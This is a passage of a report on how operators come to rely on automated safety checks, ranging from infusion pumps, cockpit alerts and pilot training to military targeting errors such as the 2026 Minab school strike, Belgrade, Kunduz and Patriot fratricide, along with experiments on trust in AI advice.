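Infusion pumps tend to show less. A pump running outside its drug library typically displays a flow rate and a volume but no drug name, so the nurse has to notice that the name is missing. The nurse who gave dexmedetomidine sixty times too fast had no sign on the screen that the dose check was off.

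A pump's dose check can also be on but use the wrong limits. Berndt and Steinheiser (2021), in *Smart pumps, smart management, safe patients*, explain that the programming screen names a care profile, the set of drugs and limits for one type of ward. If a patient moves from critical care to a general ward and nobody changes the profile, the pump keeps allowing critical-care doses. They advise nurses to review the profile at every transfer, and hospitals to check at the bedside that staff are using the library. They also cite the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' target of using the library for at least 95% of intravenous medicines. A hospital that just meets this target still runs up to one infusion in 20 without limits, so the display still matters there.

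### A message, a status sign or a refusal

A message sent when a protection is lost reaches even operators who are looking elsewhere, but protections often fail during emergencies, when people are least able to take in a message. Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, had 28 private pilots make two simulated landings. Every pilot noticed an alarm that sounded during an otherwise normal landing, but 11 did not report it or respond properly when it sounded while they were dealing with dangerous wind shear. Pilots who had already heard the alarm on the calm landing seldom missed it later, which suggests that crews should hear such alarms in training.

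People may also hear a message and not believe it. On other A330 and A340 flights that briefly lost their airspeed readings in cruise, crews tended to treat the stall warning as false. A message is also no use to someone who arrives after it is given, such as a nurse who takes over at a shift change.

A status sign that is always displayed solves that problem, but people stop looking at a sign that rarely changes. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at speed, height and similar readings far more than at the labels that show what the automation is doing, and they often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

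Designers also have to decide which state the sign should mark. A light that comes on when the protection fails is easy to see, but it stays dark if its own power or sensor fails, as the light on Northwest 255's warning unit did. A light that stays on while the protection works will go out in a power failure, but people are poor at noticing that a light has gone out. Designers can avoid the choice by showing both states, as Airbus does with green signs and amber crosses, so that a blank display means the sign itself has failed.

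Under the third design, the system does not work without the protection. This is the only design that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Berndt and Steinheiser describe a related case, in which a pump blocked a single dose. A doctor had ordered nitroglycerin at 5 mcg/kg/minute for a patient with very high blood pressure. A nurse new to the job checked the programming with two colleagues, and the pump blocked the infusion. The pharmacy confirmed the order a second time, and the nurses then checked whether the pump was on the wrong profile. The mistake came out only when the nurse called the doctor. The order should have been 5 mcg/minute, so a 70 kg patient would have received 70 times the intended dose. Everyone who checked the order had accepted it, and the nurse would probably have overridden a soft warning after the pharmacy's reassurance.

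The refusal also made a patient wait for needed treatment while staff made the calls. A pump that could not run without its library would cause the same kind of delay whenever a drug was missing from the library, for instance because the drug was new or had replaced one in short supply. Staff in a hurry might then use an ordinary pump with no limits.

A rough calculation can help with the choice. Suppose 1% of infusions have a dangerous setting, and nurses who know that the check is off miss a fifth of these:

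dangerous doses without a refusal = 0.01 × 0.20 = 2 per 1,000 infusions

Refusal is then the safer design if delay would cause comparable harm in fewer than two of every 1,000 infusions. That may well be the case on a routine ward but not in an emergency department. A hospital could let emergency staff override the refusal if the pump then shows a permanent sign and somebody reviews each override.

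If a protection fails before departure, the airline can keep the aircraft on the ground, an option it doesn't have once the aircraft is in the air. A minimum equipment list sets out which equipment may be out of order at departure. The FAA's 2024 rule requires that list to preserve the structural margins even if another failure occurs during the flight.

### Showing how far to trust an aid

The designs above treat a protection as either on or off. But some automated aids gradually become less dependable, and experimenters have tested displays that show this decline.

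McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 flight instructors a program that helped them identify and handle ice on the aircraft. Each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half were told only how reliable the program was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the program's accuracy more correctly, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

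A Swedish experiment with 59 drivers had a more mixed result. Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive User Interfaces*, simulated a self-driving car in snow and showed some of the drivers how well the car was coping. Those drivers took over faster when they had to, but also spent more time looking away from the road. This is a sensible way to use a good display, but it means the drivers had begun to rely on it to tell them when to look. If the display failed, they might be worse off than drivers who had never had it.

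### Upset training and flying by hand

A pilot who knows that a protection is gone still has to fly without it. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* states that pilots must be able to control a fly-by-wire aircraft with any or all of its protections not working.

Airlines teach this mainly through upset prevention and recovery training. By the usual definition, an aircraft is in an upset if it unintentionally pitches more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, banks more than 45 degrees, or flies at a speed unsuitable for the conditions. Pilots learn to spot and correct the drift towards an upset, then practise recovering from one in a simulator. In the FAA's sequence for a stall, the pilot first disconnects the autopilot and automatic thrust, then pushes the nose down until the stall warning stops, levels the wings, and adds thrust as needed.

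The order matters because older training often taught nearly the reverse. Pilots practised only the approach to a stall, and examiners expected them to add full power and lose as little height as possible, which rewarded keeping the nose up. Since March 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise full stalls, upset recovery and hand flying without reliable airspeed. Many simulators first needed new software because they did not reproduce how an aircraft behaves after it stalls.

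A pilot who knows the recovery procedure may still not follow it. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman and colleagues, 2017), 20 airline pilots had to recover from a simulated stall once when they expected it and once when they did not. When the stall surprised them, they had more trouble following the procedure, especially pushing the nose down.

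In a January 2013 safety alert, the FAA warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills, and asked airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low. At a pilots' union forum reported in *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012), an audience member complained that airlines expect pilots to take over by hand after any malfunction, yet normally require them to use the automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

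More hand flying would not by itself prepare an Airbus pilot for a lost protection, because the computers still enforce the limits in normal law. Airliners in cruise also generally have to use the autopilot to hold their altitude, because air traffic control separates aircraft vertically by only 1,000 feet. Pilots therefore get no practice flying by hand where the margin before a stall is smallest. They need a simulator to practise without the limits or at cruising altitude. In September 2009, Airbus recommended a training session at high altitude in both normal and alternate law.

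It is also unclear how much skill at the controls pilots lose. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

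Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found more decay in control skills. They had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less regular practice, such as long-haul crews, flew less precisely. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The two studies have compatible implications for training. An hour spent diagnosing a failed instrument probably helps more than an hour spent holding a heading, but both are useful.

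### Drills that pilots can predict

Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, and they generally know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether knowing this affects how well they respond. They gave 18 airline pilots three events that appear in every pilot's training: a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event both in its familiar training form and in a less predictable form. In the familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way. When the event was unexpected, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

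A predictable drill doesn't test the hard part, which is recognising the problem, because a pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall doesn't have to recognise one. Passing the drill is therefore weak evidence that the pilot would cope in service, and an airline's 100% pass rate may reflect how well its pilots know the syllabus.

Varying the drills appears to help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots to handle an aircraft with control problems. Half practised in a fixed, predictable way, and half practised the same problems in varied, unpredictable forms. The pilots who had varied practice did better on a later surprise test that required them to apply what they had learned to a new problem. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the training, the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasts.

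David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who spoke at the 2012 forum, said that he and others had recommended this kind of practice in the mid-1990s. They wanted pilots to practice handling a cascade of events, in which one failure sets off others and the crew can't be sure which instruments to trust. Terry Lutz, an Airbus test pilot, described a different approach, in which future aircraft would keep some basic protections even after serious failures. That would make lapses rarer, but pilots would have even less experience with them.

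### When the record system goes down

Hospitals rehearse for outages of their electronic record systems, which also disable the drug alerts. The SAFER guides, checklists that the US government publishes for these systems, recommend that hospitals keep paper forms ready, train staff to use them and hold regular drills.

Outages of electronic health records are common. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014), in *Contingency Planning for Electronic Health Record-Based Care Continuity*, surveyed 59 American healthcare organisations. Nearly all had had an unplanned outage in the previous three years, and 70% had had one lasting more than eight hours. Three reported that patients had been injured because of an outage.

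Staff often do not follow written procedures during a real outage. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 reports of safety events during outages. In 35 of them, staff had not followed the outage procedures or the hospital had none. Staff had carried out the procedures successfully in only 21. About half the reports concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned medicines. Since staff usually file such reports because something has gone wrong, these shares do not describe outages in general. They also cannot show how much drills help, because they do not distinguish hospitals that had held drills from those that had not.

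A typical drill tests whether staff can find the forms and get an order to the pharmacy, but it may not test whether anyone catches the errors the software would have caught. Lyell's students often missed such errors even when they knew the alerts were off. A hospital can put a few unsafe paper orders for fictitious patients into the drill and count how many get through. It should do so without warning, in the middle of a normal night shift when the usual expert is at home. For safety, the record system should keep running in the background.

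### Letting trainees see the automation fail

An outage is obvious to everyone, but automation can also fail while it still seems to be working. Training for these less obvious failures has to change how people behave when nothing appears to be wrong.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), who came closest to a fair test of complacency, also tested a way to reduce it in their simulated process plant. They told one group of trainees that the diagnostic aid might be wrong, and had another group experience wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice before accepting it, though still not all of them.

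The experiment had only 24 participants, 12 in each group, so it could detect a change in how much people checked far more readily than a change in how many followed bad advice. Even a drop from four people misled to one could easily be chance. The experiment also does not show whether the effect lasts through months of work with an aid that is nearly always right. Learning that a diagnosis may be wrong does not necessarily teach trainees that an alarm may fail to sound, so training should include each kind of failure that operators could meet.

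The result suggests that a warning in a manual is a poor substitute for experience. The students in Skitka's and Lyell's studies relied on their aids despite being warned.

People can also regain the habit of checking by doing the task manually for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants monitor an automated engine display while they flew a simulator. For the first 40 minutes with the automation, everyone was bad at detecting its failures. Some participants then did the engine task manually for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, they detected significantly more of its failures than those who had used it throughout.

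Scheduling regular periods of ordinary work without the protection may not have the same effect as the simulator practice unless someone tells the operators what they missed. The Polish colonoscopists already had days without their software, and their detection rate still fell. The simulator participants knew they were practising, and their turn at the controls was brief.

### Known test items in live work

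Airport security tests the staff who check X-ray images of bags during their ordinary work and tells them at once how they did. These screeners see hundreds of harmless bags for every dangerous one, and most will never see a real bomb. Threat image projection software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the weapon was a test and records a success. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports a miss. If the screener flags a bag with no added image, staff search it as usual.

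Laboratory experiments show that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

These figures suggest that adding a few test items may not be enough. If the software adds a weapon to one bag in 50, the screener still sees weapons in only 2% of bags, and Wolfe's volunteers missed a far larger share of targets at that rate than at 50%. A later series of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007), tested several remedies, most of which failed. One that worked was to give people short bursts in which targets were common and they learned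 after each picture whether they had been right. They then kept performing better when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

The experiments indicated that when targets are rare, people are less willing to answer "yes" but just as able to tell targets from other objects. A remedy that makes them more willing to answer "yes" will therefore also produce more false alarms, each of which leads to a needless bag search at an airport.

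An airport can't tell how much the software helps from the scores it collects, because those scores exist only where the software is in use. To measure the effect, the airport would have to set the software to add weapon images more often in some lanes than in others, and send covert testers with real objects through both.

Other workplaces can copy the method if the test item can do no harm. A screener can clear a projected weapon by pressing a button, but a wrong dose in a real pump could harm a patient, so hospitals should never insert one at the bedside. They could place unsafe orders for fictitious patients in a pharmacist's queue, with software that withdraws each order as soon as the pharmacist approves or rejects it. If the hospital turns off the usual alert for these orders, it can measure the share of unsafe orders that pharmacists miss when the alert fails, and use that figure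 in the break-even calculation. If pharmacists missed 20 of 100 test orders, the true share would probably be between about 13% and 29%. The pharmacists should know that the hospital uses test orders, and should see the result of each one straight away.

### Lapses that nothing detects

A notice can include only what a device or person has detected, and operators trained to fly or prescribe unaided will not start doing so without a reason. At Perpignan, the computers had detected no fault, so a louder message or a better status sign would have made no difference.

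Habits that operators always practice, such as comparing every infusion with its order, still work during a silent lapse. The training experiments show that people can learn to check more, but none shows that they keep doing so for years while the protection catches nearly every error.

The FAA calls a silent failure "latent". In 2024 it acknowledged that its earlier rules did not stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Under the new rule, designers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, or else shorten the time they can stay hidden, unless the aircraft would still meet the main safety targets with the failure present. If two failures could together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the combined chance that the relevant hidden failures are present must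 not exceed 1 in 1,000.

That limit translates into a test interval. If a part fails silently once in 100,000 flight hours on average, the chance that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 after:

0.001 × 100,000 = 100 flight hours

It must therefore be tested at least that often. The rule requires these tests as part of maintenance where the safety case depends on them.

A status sign could apply the same principle. Most signs that a protection is on show only that no fault has been reported. A pump could instead test its dose check every hour by running an impossible dose through it, with no drug flowing, and show the sign only if the check blocked the dose. Monitoring for alerts that have stopped firing does something similar for a whole hospital. The pump's test would catch a dose check that had stopped running or lost its drug library, but it would miss a wrong concentration entered by a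 nurse.

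## How commanders and targeting staff have relied on automated checks

Checks on military targets can fail because of a wrong entry, just as a pump's dose check can fail when a nurse enters the wrong concentration. Before a planned air strike, staff look up the site in a target database, compare it with a no-strike list (a database of protected places such as hospitals and schools) and ask a lawyer whether an attack would be legal. All these steps depend on someone having correctly recorded what the site is. If the database lists a school as a naval base, the lawyer assesses the strike as an attack on a naval base.

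Armed forces keep most of the relevant records secret. Outsiders learn about targeting staff's expectations only from anonymous officials or summaries that governments choose to publish, so the evidence is weaker than in aviation.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump blamed Iran. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry then found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials told The Washington Post (2026) in March that an intelligence error had probably caused the strike.

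Counts of the dead differ. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reported in March that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave a figure of at least 175. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media's toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Minab's prosecutor gave a lower total of 156 in early April. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) lists the prosecutor's breakdown as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, reported the same totals. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed, though he is an official of a country at war with the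 United States.

The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show a single site in 2013, but by 2016 the school had a fence and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry, which still listed it as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, describes the database as dating from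 the 1980s and still relying heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence had already been up for about three years, so their age cannot fully explain the error. Either nobody examined them closely, or someone saw the fence and did not think it important.

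Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and all reportedly had high confidence that the site was military. They all started from the same record, so their agreement did little to confirm it. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, also had a team for reducing civilian harm. According to The New Indian Express, the command had cut the team from ten people to one, and no member examined the site before the attack.

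### The check that staff expected from Maven

Targeting staff were using the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help planners choose and rank targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed.

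In September 2026, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Officials told its reporters that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If Maven had no such function, these staff were relying on a protection that did not exist. They would have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that the intelligence was current, even though Maven had not checked its age.

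Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first part fits Bloomberg's account quite well. If Maven was never meant to find old intelligence, anyone who expected it to do so was mistaken.

Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later went further, telling CBS News that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that human error was the likely cause. He also cautioned that people should wait for the final investigation. Palantir has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so readers cannot check them. Sankar's explanation does not settle the dispute, because "human error" would also cover a planner who trusted a check that did not exist.

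Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. That suggests Maven did not do this adequately before, though Palantir may have added a second check to one that already worked.

Bloomberg reports that some staff expected too much of Maven, but its account does not establish that the people who reviewed the Minab site were among them. To show that this expectation contributed to the strike, investigators would need to find a reviewer who skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it. Training material could show where the expectation came from.

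Some commentators doubt that AI had much to do with the error. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and a Lawfare piece argued that the fault lay with how the Defense Department worked, not with the presence of AI. A writer using the name dolos guesses in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that planners put the building on a list for a possible war before it became a school, and that it stayed there. This guess is plausible, but even if it is right, Maven may have contributed by making it possible to attack so many old targets at once.

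Sankar's own defence of the software gives an idea of the change in pace. He said that work which once took 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours. With eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that is:

50 people × 10 days × 8 hours = 4,000 hours of work, reduced to 4

He argues that the software makes checks more consistent, and it may. But people would have spent some of those 4,000 hours looking at pictures and reading files, and any of them might have noticed a playground.

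### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

CNN had described a different failure in July. Its sources said the military's target databases did warn that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said they did this out of "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's summary, the warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, and prompted staff to verify the old information again.

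In this account, the protection worked, but it was a soft limit, which users can override. Commanders overrode it, as staff in the neonatal unit overrode most of their pumps' soft warnings.

A warning that a record is old means only that the site may have changed, and most military bases stay where they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of 1,000 proposed targets carry the warning and that four of those have become civilian sites. A commander who overrides every warning will be right 396 times and will attack four civilian sites. Each override looks reasonable by itself, and the commander will seldom learn otherwise from experience, because strikes on targets with old records usually do hit bases.

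Re-checking might not have taken long. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a recent image with a record:

400 targets × 0.5 hours = 200 hours, or nine analysts for three eight-hour days

Bloomberg's sources said that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, which left only days to review more than 1,000 potential targets. Based on the figures above, lack of time would be a poor excuse unless each check took much longer or trained people were hard to find. Trained people may have been scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely fill targeting posts as early as 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

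American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command carried out the step.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts can both be true, because they concern different people and different software. They may be connected, since a commander who thought that Maven had screened the targets would have found it easier to dismiss a warning from an older database. No published evidence shows that this happened. The accounts are harder to reconcile on the reviewers' reportedly high confidence in the record, because anyone who bypassed a warning had a reason to doubt it. Perhaps the commanders saw the warning and the reviewers did not, or everyone thought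 an old record of a base was good enough. The software's logs should record which warnings appeared on the Minab record and who dismissed them.

### An investigation that remains unpublished

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. An officer from outside Central Command investigated, and lawmakers say he submitted an initial report in April. Cohen reports that the command then held on to it, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Officials disagree about why. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a notable strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and blamed the delay on failures going back years.

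In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report back until at least after the 3 November elections, although officials described the work as nearly complete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries that account and the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was continuing. On 20 October Hegseth repeated that the investigation was continuing and said the results would come when the time was right, according to *Хегсет* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Paro and Yirak, in *Palantalk*, still described the review as unreleased after 21 November.

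Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel money until he handed it over, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Both chambers also put disclosure clauses into their drafts of the annual defence bill. A UN fact-finding mission has published its own report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding concerns whether the strike was lawful, while accounts of what staff expected of Maven and which warnings they saw still rest on unnamed sources.

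### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A much older case shows that staff can accept an outdated record even when no AI is involved. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to a US House committee that July.

The CIA had meant to attack the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its officers knew the street address but not the exact position, so they estimated it from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. This is a reasonable way to find a place on foot, but it is too imprecise for aiming a bomb. The position they estimated was that of the embassy, a few hundred metres from the agency.

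Military staff then reviewed the target, partly by searching databases for protected places nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still listed it at its old address across the river, so the search found no conflict. Tenet listed the outdated databases among the main failures, along with the method of locating the target and a review process that caught neither mistake.

This was a silent lapse. The databases included the Chinese embassy, so reviewers had good reason to think the search covered it, and they had no warning that the entry had been wrong for three years. The amiodarone alert in Boston failed in a similar way.

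Tenet also described an intelligence officer who doubted that the building was the arms agency, though he did not know it was an embassy. He told colleagues about his doubts, but the attack went ahead. As with the analyst's note about Minab, someone had useful information that never reached the people approving the strike in a form they could act on.

China rejected the American explanation for the 1999 attack in Belgrade, and some journalists have argued that it was deliberate. If the official account is right, reviewers accepted a false record without software like Maven, so a similar error by reviewers using Maven would not by itself show that the software was at fault. A fair test would compare how often reviewers catch outdated records with and without Maven.

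### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. MSF had given the American military the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the building was on the no-strike list.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, summarised the first investigation in November 2015, and Central Command published a fuller, partly redacted report in April 2016. According to these accounts, the aircraft took off more than an hour early because troops needed support, and the crew left without their normal briefing or the no-strike list. A communications system then failed in flight, so the crew could not receive updates or send video.

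Afghan forces wanted the aircraft to support an attack on a Taliban-held building. The crew had moved to a more distant orbit because they believed somebody had fired a missile at them, and when they entered the building's coordinates from that range, their sensors pointed to an open field. They looked for a building that matched the description they had heard and settled on the hospital. When they returned to a closer orbit, the system pointed correctly to the intended building, but the crew trusted their visual match instead.

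The aircrew's missing list is hard to classify as an announced or a silent lapse because the answer depends on what they knew. The lapse was silent if they thought the data had loaded. If they realised they had no list on board, it was in effect announced, and they could have asked headquarters to check the target.

About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry. This protection had not lapsed, but it depended on a person making the comparison, and nobody did in that minute. The crew may have taken headquarters' lack of objection as approval, but this is an inference. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the gunship had stopped firing by the time headquarters understood what was happening.

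Automation bias explains little about Kunduz, where the crew trusted their own judgement over a machine that was right by the end. They would have spared the hospital if they had trusted the coordinates more. At Minab, more doubt about the database might have saved the school. A general instruction to trust computers less would therefore help in some cases and do harm in others.

### Patriot and Aegis

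At Minab and Belgrade, staff were reassured when automated checks showed no conflict. American soldiers operating the Patriot missile system made the opposite kind of error in 2003, when they acted on a false alarm and shot down friendly aircraft. The Patriot is a ground-based system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire with little human involvement.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, and that the soldiers operating the battery had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery did not detect the Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked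 it as friendly, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The soldiers could not notice this lapse, because they had no way to tell a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter from an aircraft that had none.

A day or so later, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but killed no one. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, describes this case in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that they could not fire. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, which removed the safeguard. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired, although no one had intended to launch.

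In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot worked largely automatically, a design meant for heavy missile attacks, and that operators learned to trust its software. Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even one false classification per million observations would produce several. Almost every target the computer could mistake for a threat was friendly, so an alarm deserved much less trust than it would in the war the designers had expected.

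In their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues contrast the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which can also detect, track and engage targets automatically. They argue that the Army's practice encouraged soldiers to let the Patriot work by itself, whereas the Navy expected a ship's officers to set up, supervise and adjust the automation, and trained them to do so. If they are right, two organisations with similar machines can come to depend on them to quite different degrees.

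The record of Aegis ships complicates this contrast, because keeping people closely involved guards against some machine errors but leaves more room for human ones. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In December 2024, shortly after Kahn and colleagues published their study, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting. Both aviators survived.

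Patriot batteries in 2003 also watched a far busier sky than most ships do and often lacked good communications with other units. Researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how many it misclassified to separate the effects of training from those of circumstances. They could then examine how often each service's crews corrected the machine.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a rival explanation, tracing accidents such as those involving the *Vincennes* and the Patriot to how armed forces acquire and develop software. Developers often settle the requirements early and don't hear from operators until displays and alarms are expensive to change. The operators then have to work with a confusing screen, and investigators blame them for misreading it.

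If Kahn and colleagues are right, crews who move from the Army's training to the Navy's should catch more of the computer's mistakes on the same equipment, whereas if Ding is right, better displays should help crews even when their training stays the same. Both effects could be real. The Patriot provides some support for each, because soldiers learned to trust the system and its criteria were too broad. The *Vincennes* fits Ding's account better than one based on excessive trust, because the crew acted against what the computer showed.

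### Experiments on military judgements

Case histories cannot show how common automation bias is among people who make such decisions, so researchers have begun to test for it in experiments. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest such experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft in pictures, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how the advice was described and measured how much each person knew about AI.

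People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff more dependent on a system, although the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, whereas officers know more about aircraft, work under orders and are held accountable for mistakes. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is good, so a high rate of switching is not by itself evidence of bias.

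In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants images in a simulated drone mission. Participants had to decide whether each image showed an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire. A robot or an on-screen agent then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not soldiers, and the images appeared only briefly, which left people uncertain and probably made them easier to sway.

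Researchers have mostly asked serving officers about their attitudes. Paul Lushenko, an American Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at US war colleges and reported in 2023 that they might support using AI-enabled weapons they did not trust. Like Skitka's students, sceptical officers may still depend on software when they are busy.

An experiment closer to the dispute over Minab would give officers a set of target files to review under realistic time pressure. A few files would contain an outdated record and a recent picture that contradicts it. The researchers would tell one group that the software screens for old intelligence, tell a second that it does not, and have a third work without the software. If the first group opened fewer of the pictures than the others, that would be direct evidence that officers check less when they believe a protection exists, even if it does not.

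## Putting an AI legality check into a chain of command

A legality check is an automated test of whether a proposed strike would break the law of armed conflict or the force's own rules. Maven may not have included one when the war with Iran began. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six baseline capabilities, including target management, computer-vision detections and generative AI, but no legality check. The list is not exhaustive, so Maven could still have had one.

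A force can assemble such a check from several parts. Most already exist in some form, and each can stop working without anyone noticing.

### The parts of a legality check

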